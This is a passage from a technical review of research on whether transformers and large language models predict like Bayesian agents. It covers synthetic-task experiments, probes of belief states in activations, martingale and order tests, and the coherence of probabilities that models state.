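Transformers can also get the posterior wrong. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tested whether a transformer could infer which kind of rule produced a sequence. Half of the sequences came from an arbitrary mapping of 16 symbols, and half from a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps round at 16. Two input-output pairs that fit a rotation should raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.94, and a third should raise it to 0.995. With the numbers 0 to 15 as symbols, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters was off by 0.12 bits. The researchers then changed which number each symbol stood for from one sequence to the next, and supplied a header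 from which the network could recover the symbols' order. This would not change a Bayesian's conclusions, but the network's error rose to 1.28 bits, and its implied probability of a rotation was off by 0.92 on average.

The failure persisted when Dalal and colleagues enlarged the network to 316 million parameters. The difficulty was in combining the lookup with arithmetic. Changing the labels did no harm for rules that need no arithmetic, such as swapping symbols in pairs. Unfamiliar symbols were not the cause, because scrambled labels that stayed the same throughout training gave an error of only 0.009 bits. Reading the header was not the cause either, because a network trained only on that task did it perfectly.

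More layers and training do help Transformers use some kinds of hidden structure. In one of Feder and Urbanke's sources, each of 16 labels stands for a pair of values that evolve independently, and the assignment of labels to pairs changes with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, a Bayesian predictor that uses the pairs has a loss 0.038 bits per symbol above that of a predictor told the source's exact probabilities, compared with 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that ignores them. Two-layer Transformers had an excess loss of 0.13 to 0.14 bits, so they had gained nothing from the hidden structure. Eight-layer Transformers with more training had an excess loss of 0.040 bits.

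Feder and Urbanke tested whether a network makes the same mistakes as a Bayesian predictor with the same prior. They trained Transformers on pairs with a fixed labelling, then scrambled the labels without warning. A Bayesian predictor that still assumes the old labelling keeps treating the two values as independent, however much more data it sees. After 1,024 symbols, its loss was 2.299 bits per symbol above that of the fully informed predictor, and the Transformer's was 2.309 bits above. This match is better evidence than a good score on familiar data, because training never rewarded the network for these mistakes.

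Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, have a proof as well as measurements. Their tasks are regression problems, in which a prompt gives several inputs with noisy outputs and the network must predict the output for a new input. As with log loss, the expected error is an unavoidable part plus a gap to the Bayesian prediction, which they measure by the squared difference and call the Bayes gap. For *N* training prompts with *p* examples each, they prove that the average gap is at most of the order of

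$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}$$

ignoring logarithms, where *m* is the number of features the network computes, *d* is the dimension of an example, and *α* measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction depends on the examples. More features shrink the first term but need more data to keep the second small. The proof covers only a simplified Transformer that gives every example equal attention, and it assumes that training finds the best parameters.

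They also trained an ordinary Transformer with the GPT-2 design on a mixture of linear and non-linear problems. The gap fell as *N* and *p* grew. A formula of the predicted kind that used both explained 91 per cent of the variation in the gap, while *N* alone explained 3 per cent and *p* alone 2 per cent. With enough training, the network's error closely tracked the Bayesian predictor's. After a few examples, the network's error also approached that of a predictor given the family the problem came from.

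### Memorising the training tasks

In Wakayama and Suzuki's set-up, every training prompt has a new function. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) had examined what happens when the functions repeat. Each task was a list of eight weights for a linear function. The researchers drew a fixed number of tasks from a Gaussian distribution and trained Transformers only on prompts from those tasks, each with up to 16 noisy examples.

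This gives two Bayesian predictors to compare the network with. A memorising predictor puts all its prior probability on the training tasks and averages them according to how well each fits the prompt. A generalising predictor uses the whole Gaussian as its prior, which in this case amounts to ridge regression, a way of fitting a line while keeping the coefficients small. The memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss, so a perfectly trained network should match it.

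With up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the memorising predictor and performed poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of the generalising predictor, as measured by mean squared difference. More training data per task brought the network closer to the memorising predictor below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to the generalising one above it. Above the threshold, the network could solve tasks it had never seen, but its training loss was slightly higher than it could have been. Raventós and colleagues therefore called its behaviour non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* reports a similar shift for linear functions under another definition of diversity.

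In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same two predictors in three settings: regression, classification, and guessing the next ball drawn from an urn. They scored each network from 0, for behaving like the generalising predictor, to 1, for behaving like the memorising one. Training on more tasks moved the score towards 0. At intermediate numbers of tasks, training for longer moved it back towards 1, so a network could learn to generalise and later lose the ability.

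They explain both effects as a trade-off. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but a network needs a more complex solution to implement it, because it has to store every task. If *N* is the amount of training and *D* the number of tasks, the log odds in favour of memorising are

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) \;-\; \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

where Δ*L* is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss and the last term is its extra complexity, which they estimate by compressing code and data for each predictor. The advantage in loss counts for more as training continues, while the complexity penalty stays the same. They averaged the two predictors with these weights, fitted only the three constants *α*, *β* and *γ*, and predicted the networks' outputs well. For regression, the average explained 97 per cent of the variation.

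Studies differ on what happens when there are very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that networks kept getting closer to the generalising predictor throughout training. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards memorising even with that many tasks, and their formula implies that the time networks take to switch to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks also memorised more.

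Wurgaft and colleagues say that whether any of this is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. The generalising predictor is exactly Bayesian for the Gaussian prior, and choosing it can be rational for a learner that prefers simple solutions. That is reasonable, but it means accepting that the network's prior depends on the network's size and the length of training as well as the training data.

The weighted average also departs from Bayes' rule because training fixes the weights on the two predictors, so they don't change during a prompt. A Bayesian who was unsure whether a task was new would shift towards the generalising predictor once the examples stopped fitting any training task. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and tested their formula on training tasks, where this difference matters least.

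All these comparisons use predictions, and two predictors with different beliefs can make the same prediction. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair and someone split evenly between biases of 0.8 and 0.2 both give the first flip a 0.5 chance of heads. But if they had to imagine a thousand flips, the first person would produce about 500 heads and the second about 800 or 200.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) use this idea in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* to recover a network's implied beliefs. They let the network continue a sequence with its own samples, estimate the task from the result, and repeat. The spread of estimates shows the implied prior when the prompt is empty and the implied posterior when the prompt contains data. For a network trained on coins of every bias, both were close to the exact distributions. Networks trained on urns, regression and Markov chains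 showed the same shift from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grew.

In one case, a network trained on eight regression tasks, the recovered posterior matched the memorising one on familiar prompts but neither the memorising nor the generalising one on new tasks. Aswadi and colleagues cannot tell whether the network departs from both or their method fails on new tasks. The method is valid only if the network's own continuations have certain statistical symmetries (for coins, the order of flips must make no difference in the long run), and Aswadi and colleagues could not verify that a trained network meets this condition.

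### The posterior as a point in a triangle

A more direct approach is to look for the posterior inside the network. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) does this for hidden Markov processes. With three hidden states, the posterior is three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner means certainty about one state, and the centre means all three are equally likely. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex.

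Each new symbol *x* moves the point. If *b* is the row of current probabilities, the new row is

$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the entry in row *i* and column *j* of *T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> is the probability that a process in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. The denominator adds up the new entries so that the result sums to 1. This is the calculation that gave 0.74 and 0.84 for the exchanged coins. The point is an adequate summary of the past because, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) sets out, the probability of any future sequence is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates.

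Shai and colleagues used Mess3, a process with three states and three symbols. Plotting the posterior for every possible sequence as a point produces an intricate fractal. The researchers trained a Transformer to predict only the next symbol, then recorded its activations, the 64 numbers it had computed by the end of its last layer. They used linear regression to find a fixed set of weights for converting these numbers into three probabilities. The points from this linear readout reproduced the fractal, which appeared gradually during training. Weights fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the rest, and the pattern collapsed when the researchers shuffled which posterior belonged to which input.

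Mess3 cannot show whether a network stores the posterior or only its forecast of the next symbol. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) notes that the process's posteriors and next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, so either would yield the same fractal. Shai and colleagues' other process is a better test of this, because many of its 36 possible posteriors give the same next forecast. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third indicating whether they differ. Distances between the readout's points matched distances between the true posteriors (*R*² = 0.95) much better than distances between the forecasts (*R*² = 0.31), so the network was keeping information that it would need only later. The readout worked only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers.

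A successful readout shows that the activations contain the posterior in an easily extracted form, but not that the network uses what the readout extracts. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether it does in Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network. They fitted the usual readout, which recovered the posteriors with a mean squared error of 0.00009. When they then changed the activations so that the readout would give a different posterior, the network's forecast hardly changed.

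This happens because regression sets the weight on each independent direction in the activations to the direction's covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction that barely varies can therefore get a huge weight from a slight correlation. In the Mess3 network, one direction with a variance of about 10<sup>−18</sup> accounted for 92 per cent of the readout's squared weight. The clearest picture of the posterior came from directions that the network does not use. When Emneby and colleagues penalised large weights, the readout's error rose to 0.004 and the fractal looked distorted, but steering mostly worked, with an error in the forecasts of 0.002 instead of 0.21.

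Even the successful steering provides little evidence about how the model updates. Emneby and colleagues changed the activations at the last step before the output, and in Mess3 the posterior and the forecast are interchangeable. Their result shows which directions set the forecast, but not how earlier layers combined the evidence. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for a circuit that performs Bayesian updates either. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a stricter standard. States found in the activations must predict the process's transitions on new data, altering those states must have the specific effect expected, and the results must be compared with those of an untrained transformer.

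### From artificial data to human text

In all these experiments the researchers chose the family of tasks, so they knew the prior or could choose between two candidates. Nobody can write down either the memorising or the generalising predictor for human text. Wurgaft and colleagues' trade-off doesn't settle which one a language model would resemble, because the variety of text favours generalising while large networks and long training favour memorising. Feder and Urbanke think the match with a Bayesian should fail where the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family, because there is then no well-defined Bayesian to imitate.

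Shai and colleagues' processes were also much simpler than natural language. They had three to five hidden states and at most three symbols, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. For natural language, the posterior would have more dimensions than the network's activations, so a model could keep only a compressed version. Researchers also could not calculate the exact posterior for comparison. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* avoids this problem by giving already trained language models sequences from hidden Markov processes in the prompt. But its readouts use the same unpenalised regression that failed Emneby and colleagues' test.

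Success on one artificial task also doesn't reliably predict success on the next. In the rotation experiment, changing the labels was enough to make the network fail. Some of the predictions can still be tested on language models without knowing their prior. Feder and Urbanke expect that a wrong assumption about unfamiliar text will still hurt a model's predictions however long the prompt is. They also expect the model to adapt to a sudden change in the source as slowly as a Bayesian who believes that the source never changes.

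## Do the next-token predictions of large language models fit any single prior?

Nobody can write down the prior of a large language model, so researchers cannot work out its correct predictions as they did for small transformers. They can still check whether the probabilities a model gives to its next token fit some prior of a particular kind. (The probabilities a model states in words can differ from these, and so can the answers it reaches by reasoning.)

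Every next-token predictor fits some prior, because its own probabilities for whole continuations can serve as that prior. A test therefore has to specify the kind of prior, and it can refute only a narrower claim, such as that a model predicts coin flips as if each coin had a fixed bias.

### Exchangeability and the martingale property

A predictor treats a sequence as exchangeable if it gives the same probability to every reordering of it. The agent in the two-coin example gives 0.08 to each of heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. Bruno de Finetti proved that any predictor that treats an endless series of flips as exchangeable predicts exactly like a Bayesian mixture over coins of fixed bias, for some prior over the biases. The converse also holds, so a predictor that fails exchangeability fits no prior over coins of fixed bias.

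Exchangeability has a consequence that is easier to test. If order carries no information, the next flip and the fifth flip from now must have the same probability of heads, given the same evidence. In symbols, for any *k*,

$$P(X_{n+1}=x \mid x_{1:n}) = P(X_{n+k}=x \mid x_{1:n})$$

The right-hand side is the average of the forecasts the predictor would make after seeing the flips in between, weighted by its own probabilities for those flips. Feeding a predictor samples from its own predictions should therefore leave its forecast unchanged on average, which is called the martingale property.

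Suppose the two-coin agent has seen one head, so its forecast is 0.68, and it imagines a second flip. The table compares the agent with a predictor that is slightly too confident after two heads.

| Imagined second flip | Probability | Agent's next forecast | Overconfident predictor's next forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 0.68 | 0.765 | 0.8 |
| Tails | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | | 0.68 | 0.704 |

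The overconfident predictor's forecast drifts up by 0.024 without any new evidence. It also violates exchangeability, since it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.068 and heads-tails-heads 0.080.

Drift isn't always a mistake, though. If someone swaps the coin with probability 0.1 after every flip, as in the earlier example, the correct probability of heads after one head is 0.644 for the next flip and 0.615 for the one after. An agent with these forecasts is perfectly Bayesian, but it doesn't treat the flips as exchangeable.

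### The first large test

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the martingale test to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. None of the models reasoned before predicting. The researchers motivate the test with a drug trial in which half of the 100 patients have reported their results and a language model fills in the rest. If the martingale property fails, the model's forecast for a patient can depend on how many other patients' results it has already generated. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination, because the model changes its prediction by querying itself.

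In the main coin experiment, each model saw 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and then generated many continuations. Falck and colleagues measured the drift in these continuations and compared it with the range produced by a real Bayesian predictor. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within that range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 flips, models left the range more often.

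The failures over 100 flips are weak evidence against approximately Bayesian prediction. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of going off course at each flip, it would do so in 22 per cent of the 25-flip continuations and 63 per cent of the 100-flip ones. Falck and colleagues concentrate on short continuations for this reason. The models did worse on the other two tasks, which also used short continuations. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. On invented patient records written in words, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated.

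The comparison used a specific prior, but the result doesn't depend much on that choice. After 50 or more observations, all reasonably smooth priors over a fixed bias lead to nearly the same predictions, so a clear failure is evidence against all of them, though not against priors that allow the source to change. The failure also doesn't show that a model's predictions are far from Bayesian ones, because even a small drift can be statistically unmistakable.

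### Giving more weight to recent flips

There is some evidence that models do predict as if a coin's bias changes. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the probabilities that open models with up to 12 billion parameters gave to "heads" and "tails". Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing example flips improved the forecasts more than stating the bias did, and as few as three examples improved them considerably.

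The researchers then showed the models 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.75, followed by 50 with a bias of 0.25. The forecasts moved roughly as a Bayesian's would, but the best fit came from a rule that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor *γ* at each flip. A Bayesian who assumes the coin's bias is fixed has *γ* = 1. The fitted value was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, so all past flips together count for at most about eight flips in the first model and two in the second. Instruction tuning lowered *γ* for Llama but raised it for Mistral-7B, from 0.69 to 0.91.

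Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating. A *γ* of 0.47 is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Starting from a uniform prior, the discounted rule gives heads a probability of 0.99 after five heads in a row, whereas a Bayesian who starts from the same prior and assumes the coin doesn't change gives 0.86. But the coin did change in this experiment, so some discounting was appropriate.

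The discounted rule also shows that a model could pass the martingale test and still fit no prior over fixed coins. Suppose the current forecast is *p* and the past evidence has total weight *N*. After a head the forecast becomes (*γNp* + 1)/(*γN* + 1), and after a tail it becomes *γNp*/(*γN* + 1). The average of these two forecasts, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*, is exactly *p*, so the forecast doesn't drift on average. But the order of the flips still matters, which it wouldn't under a prior over fixed coins. With *γ* = 0.5 and a uniform prior, tails-heads-heads has a probability of 0.078 and heads-heads-tails only 0.047.

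Newer and larger models are not always closer to the Bayesian answer. *BayesBench* (2026) used sequences of 100 coin flips and compared each forecast with that of a Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior. Forecasts usually moved in the right direction, more clearly in larger models, but smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5 and larger ones frequently went too near 0 or 1. These extreme forecasts may not reflect the models' beliefs about the coin, because the prompt asked them to predict the next flip. Someone who thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance and wants to be right as often as possible should answer "heads" every time. A model trained to give good answers may put nearly all its probability on "heads" for the same reason.

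### Averaging over orderings

The best-known reply to Falck and colleagues, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues, 2025), accepts that the order of examples affects a model's predictions and measures how much this increases log loss. It records the model's prediction for each of many orderings of the same examples, then averages the predictions. Because the logarithm is concave, the log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of the individual predictions. The difference is the average extra loss from reading the examples in one arbitrary order.

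This loss can be small even when order matters a good deal. Suppose one ordering leads to a forecast of 0.60 and another to 0.76, and the true probability is 0.68. Picking one of the two orderings at random adds about 0.022 bits of loss per flip compared with averaging their forecasts.

In the revised version of their paper, Chlon and colleagues measured the averaged predictions of two open base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the KL divergence, in bits, between these predictions and those of a Bayesian with a standard prior.

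| Task | Model | 4 examples | 16 examples | 256 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flips | 7B | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| Coin flips | 14B | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Four possible symbols | 7B | 0.116 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Four possible symbols | 14B | 0.132 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

The evidence comes from short prompts, because by 256 examples, where the match is excellent, copying the observed frequencies gives nearly the same forecast. After four flips, both models were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequencies, by 0.13 to 0.15 bits. They did not treat an outcome as almost impossible just because it had not yet occurred. On a harder task, predicting the output of a noisy straight line, the 7B model was still 0.47 bits from the Bayesian prediction after 16 examples, but it was closer to that prediction than to one based on the best-fitting line alone.

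Chlon and colleagues also looked for the cause of the order effects. When they trained small transformers without the usual position codes on coin flips, order had no effect beyond rounding error. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position codes at each example reduced the variance due to order about 21-fold and slightly reduced accuracy. The same change ruined performance on a task where the order of the examples was part of the question, so developers can't simply remove the codes from a general-purpose model.

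The model's activations seem to encode a count of the flips. Copying the part that carried this count from one prompt into another moved the output 85 to 88 per cent of the way to the first prompt's output. Copying random directions had almost no effect.

These results support a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. Averaging over orderings removes order effects from any predictor, Bayesian or not, so it can't by itself show that a model is "Bayesian in expectation". It also doesn't remove drift, since the overconfident predictor in the first table uses only the number of heads and tails and averaging would leave it unchanged. The first version of the paper treated the martingale property and indifference to order as equivalent. They aren't, because the overconfident predictor ignores order but lacks the martingale property, and the discounted rule has that property even though order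 affects its predictions. The revised version concedes that order effects refute an exact match with a Bayesian posterior, and argues only that predictions can have nearly the same log loss as a Bayesian's, which the measurements support for coin flips.

### Stabilising the drift

Coin flips are an unusual use of a language model. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on multiple-choice questions. They told each model to answer the same question repeatedly in a single output, so that its earlier answers stayed in its context, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the options each time. These probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

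Kim and colleagues found two ways to reduce the early drift. One was to put a few independently sampled answers to the question into the prompt. The other was to fine-tune the model so that its early probabilities matched those it would reach several answers later. Combining them worked best.

But the beliefs a model settles on may be worse than the ones it started with. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, when asked once in the normal way and when its repeated answers were averaged.

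| Benchmark | Asked once | Repeated answers | Repeated answers with five sampled answers in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyMMLU | 61.2 | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| AI2-ARC | 80.5 | 62.6 | 80.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0 | 50.0 | 78.0 |

Without the sampled answers, the process lowered the model's score by up to 28 percentage points. Lower drift also didn't reliably improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On AI2-ARC, the fine-tuned model's average calibration error was 0.19 with one sampled answer in the prompt and 0.08 with five, compared with 0.13 for the original model asked once.

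Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 passes every test of drift and order, because it matches a Bayesian who is certain that the coin is fair. Fine-tuning a model for self-consistency could in principle make it equally unresponsive to evidence. The experiments do show that a few extra lines in the prompt can largely remove a violation found in one set-up, so such a violation isn't a fixed property of the model.

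### An exact posterior from 86 million programs

These tests check for consistency with some prior from a broad class. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) chose one prior and calculated its predictions exactly. They defined a simple computer with five instructions and ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, with a limit of 1,024 steps. Shorter programs got more weight, as in Solomonoff induction, but this set of programs is small enough that the posterior needs no approximation.

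In one task, a model was given up to eight inputs to a hidden program with their outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. In the other, it was given the output of a program one symbol at a time and had to predict whether the next symbol would be 0, 1 or the end of the string. Ozelim and Zenil tested 105 configurations of open and proprietary models. Token probabilities were available for 81 of these configurations, covering 46 models. For the proprietary models, they were available only with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. The newest of these models was GPT-5.6, from July 2026.

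The researchers scored each model by how close its probabilities were to the exact posterior. A perfect match scores 1, the worst possible predictor scores 0, and assigning equal probability to 0, 1 and "end" scores 0.5. Of the 46 models, 45 scored below 0.5, although the most accurate ones answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly. One of these, GPT-4o from May 2024, scored 0.43. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86 per cent correctly and scored 0.33. The only model above 0.5, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.51 but answered only about a third of the questions correctly at full precision. Larger open models gave more correct answers but were no closer to the posterior. Instruction tuning moved models further from it in both families where the researchers could compare.

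Ozelim and Zenil explain why it would be wrong to conclude that the models reason worse than random typing. The prompts mentioned a fixed program but never described the computer, the preference for short programs or the limits on length and running time. A rational agent with a different idea of what a "program" is would also be far from the posterior. The distance therefore reflects both the model's prior and its updating, and nobody can separate the two from this experiment.

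The posterior also predicted the test strings poorly. Ozelim and Zenil had selected equal numbers of strings of each length from three to eight, whereas under their prior most strings end sooner. On the actual symbols, the exact posterior had a log loss of 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for the typist. The language model predicted the strings better than the posterior did in 39 of the 80 runs with complete data.

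Predictions about where a string ends account for 89 per cent of the distance in the second task. When the researchers looked only at how the models divided their probability between 0 and 1, the gap shrank to about a third of its size, but 69 of 80 runs were still further from the posterior than the typist was. This is reasonable evidence that the models' default predictions don't match this particular prior. A prior based on a different computer or a different preference among programs might still fit them well.

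### Can the benchmark rule out rival priors?

Ozelim and Zenil partly address this with the bound from the coin example. If a Bayesian mixture gives the true program a prior weight of *w*, its total log loss is at most −log₂ *w*. This holds for any prior, so if a model is such a mixture, its total loss on a string sets an upper limit on the prior weight of the program that produced the string.

The total loss exceeded 10 bits in 86.7 per cent of nearly 24,000 combinations of model and string, and 20 bits in 39.3 per cent. A rival prior would therefore have to give the true program a weight below about one in a thousand in most cases, and below one in a million in many.

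Weights this small are normal for a prior over programs. The strings averaged 6.5 symbols, counting the end as a symbol, so the random typist's average total loss was about 10 bits and the exact posterior's was about 17. Losses of this size cannot be a sign that a model lacks a prior, because Ozelim and Zenil's own Bayesian predictor has them too.

The trend in the losses is more revealing, because the losses of a mixture that includes the true program must shrink toward zero as a string gets longer. At the eighth symbol, the models were still losing about 2.3 bits per step, though most of that loss again came from predicting the end of the string. The losses for the 0s and 1s alone were already shrinking, and Ozelim and Zenil say these provide no evidence against a Bayesian mixture. They also prove that no finite test can exclude every prior, because a prior can always give the true program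 so little weight that the predictor starts to learn only after the test has ended.

Another of their results looks like a more direct sign of incoherence, but it doesn't exclude every prior either. As the models saw more examples, they lost a correct answer about once for every two they gained, compared with once for every nine for the exact posterior. That higher rate is suspicious, but a Bayesian can also lose a correct answer. Suppose the true program has a weight of 0.2 and two rivals have 0.5 and 0.3, and only the 0.3 rival gives the wrong answer to the question. The correct answer starts with a probability of 0.7. If the next example eliminates the 0.5 rival, that falls to 0.4 and the wrong answer becomes more probable.

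Ozelim and Zenil propose to repeat the experiment with prompts that describe the computer, the prior, the limits and how they selected the strings. If the models' predictions then moved close to the posterior, a different prior must have caused most of the original distance. If they did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model that answers without reasoning might be unable to compute the predictions of 86 million programs even with the right prior.

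## Are the probabilities that language models state coherent, and does reasoning help?

A language model can state a probability in words as well as assign one to its next token. If a user asks how likely a Democrat is to win the 2028 US presidential election, the model may reason before answering with a number. Most models contradict themselves when asked related questions in separate conversations. But models that reason update on the evidence they are given much more accurately than models that don't, though on some problems they also need to run code to do so.

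### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose exactly one of two outcomes must happen, and someone gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.5. If they treat these as fair prices, they will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the first outcome happens, and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if the second does. They pay 1.10 and get back 1, so they lose 0.10 either way. A set of bets that loses whatever happens is called a Dutch book. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use this example in *From Prompts to Posteriors* and note that a Dutch book exists exactly when someone's probabilities break one of the basic axioms of probability. A researcher can therefore test for incoherence without knowing the outcome.

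*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the profit the other side can guarantee when the total stake is capped at 1. Under that cap, half a ticket of each kind earns the other side a guaranteed 0.05. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, which also differ from the stated ones by 0.05. The guaranteed profit always equals the largest change that any single probability needs to reach the nearest coherent set. Like any test of coherence, this does not measure accuracy.

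In an early test, all four language models gave incoherent probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, and told them to reply with only a number. Coherent probabilities follow rules such as P(A) + P(B and not A) = P(A or B). The models' answers deviated from these rules in the same direction as people's do, though larger models deviated less.

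Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models hold coherent probabilities but pull each answer towards 0.5. Suppose the three underlying probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so the first two add up to the third, and each answer moves a fifth of the way to 0.5. The answers are then 0.26, 0.18 and 0.34, and the sum of the first two exceeds the third by 0.10. This explanation fits the pattern, but so does a rival one in which random noise distorts each judgement.

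### Separate conversations

Filbry and colleagues tested three rules on forecasting questions, with ten scenarios for each. An event and its opposite must have probabilities that sum to 1, a stricter condition can't be more likely than a looser one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. These are some of the answers from Gemini-2.5-Pro, with a low reasoning setting:

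| First question | Answer | Second question, in a separate conversation | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% |
| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% |
| Will conflict between India and Pakistan kill at least 1,000 people before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

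Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B and the non-reasoning Qwen-2.5-32B broke most of the rules in more than half of the scenarios when the questions came in separate conversations. The rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma when the questions came in one conversation, with the earlier answers visible. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no common representation that lasts from one conversation to the next.

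These rates exaggerate the problem somewhat, because even small discrepancies count and the models' answers include some randomness. Some of the paired descriptions also aren't quite equivalent. For example, a court can block a restriction temporarily without striking it down.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, at their default reasoning settings, for the probabilities of 14 related events about a share's next daily return. The profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. At least one of Mistral Small 3.2's probabilities was therefore typically about 20 percentage points from its value in the nearest coherent set. Randomness can't explain the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, because it gave the same answer on all five attempts to 95 per cent of questions. More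 coherent models tended to be more accurate.

GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when all 14 questions came in one prompt. Irrelevant remarks from the user made it less coherent. When the user mentioned having had coffee, or having a phone battery at 70 per cent, the guaranteed profit from betting against the model increased, and some remarks increased it about tenfold. It increased most when the user reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent or said they were optimistic.

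The strongest models do much better. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models in October 2026, all of which reasoned before answering. In one problem, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives their track records. The correct probability that a newspaper called the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall probability of closing is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call, then compared the model's direct answer for the overall probability with the one its other answers implied.

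| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

Near a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The average gap was 1.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5. Almost all the incoherence came from problems that described the evidence in words such as "usually", or that linked several claims. All seven models were nearly exact on simple problems that gave every number.

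Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate lasting contradictions from those caused by unstable answers. GLM's contradictions mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would help. Gemini's persisted, and so did a small part of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Longer reasoning didn't help, since a model's answers were no more coherent under the wording that led it to reason more. But this test compared only different amounts of reasoning, so it doesn't show how coherent the answers would be without any.

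### Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld

A model whose probabilities are coherent at one moment may still update them wrongly on new evidence. Filbry and colleagues used two games to compare each model's updating with that of a Bayesian oracle, a program that applies Bayes' rule to the same evidence.

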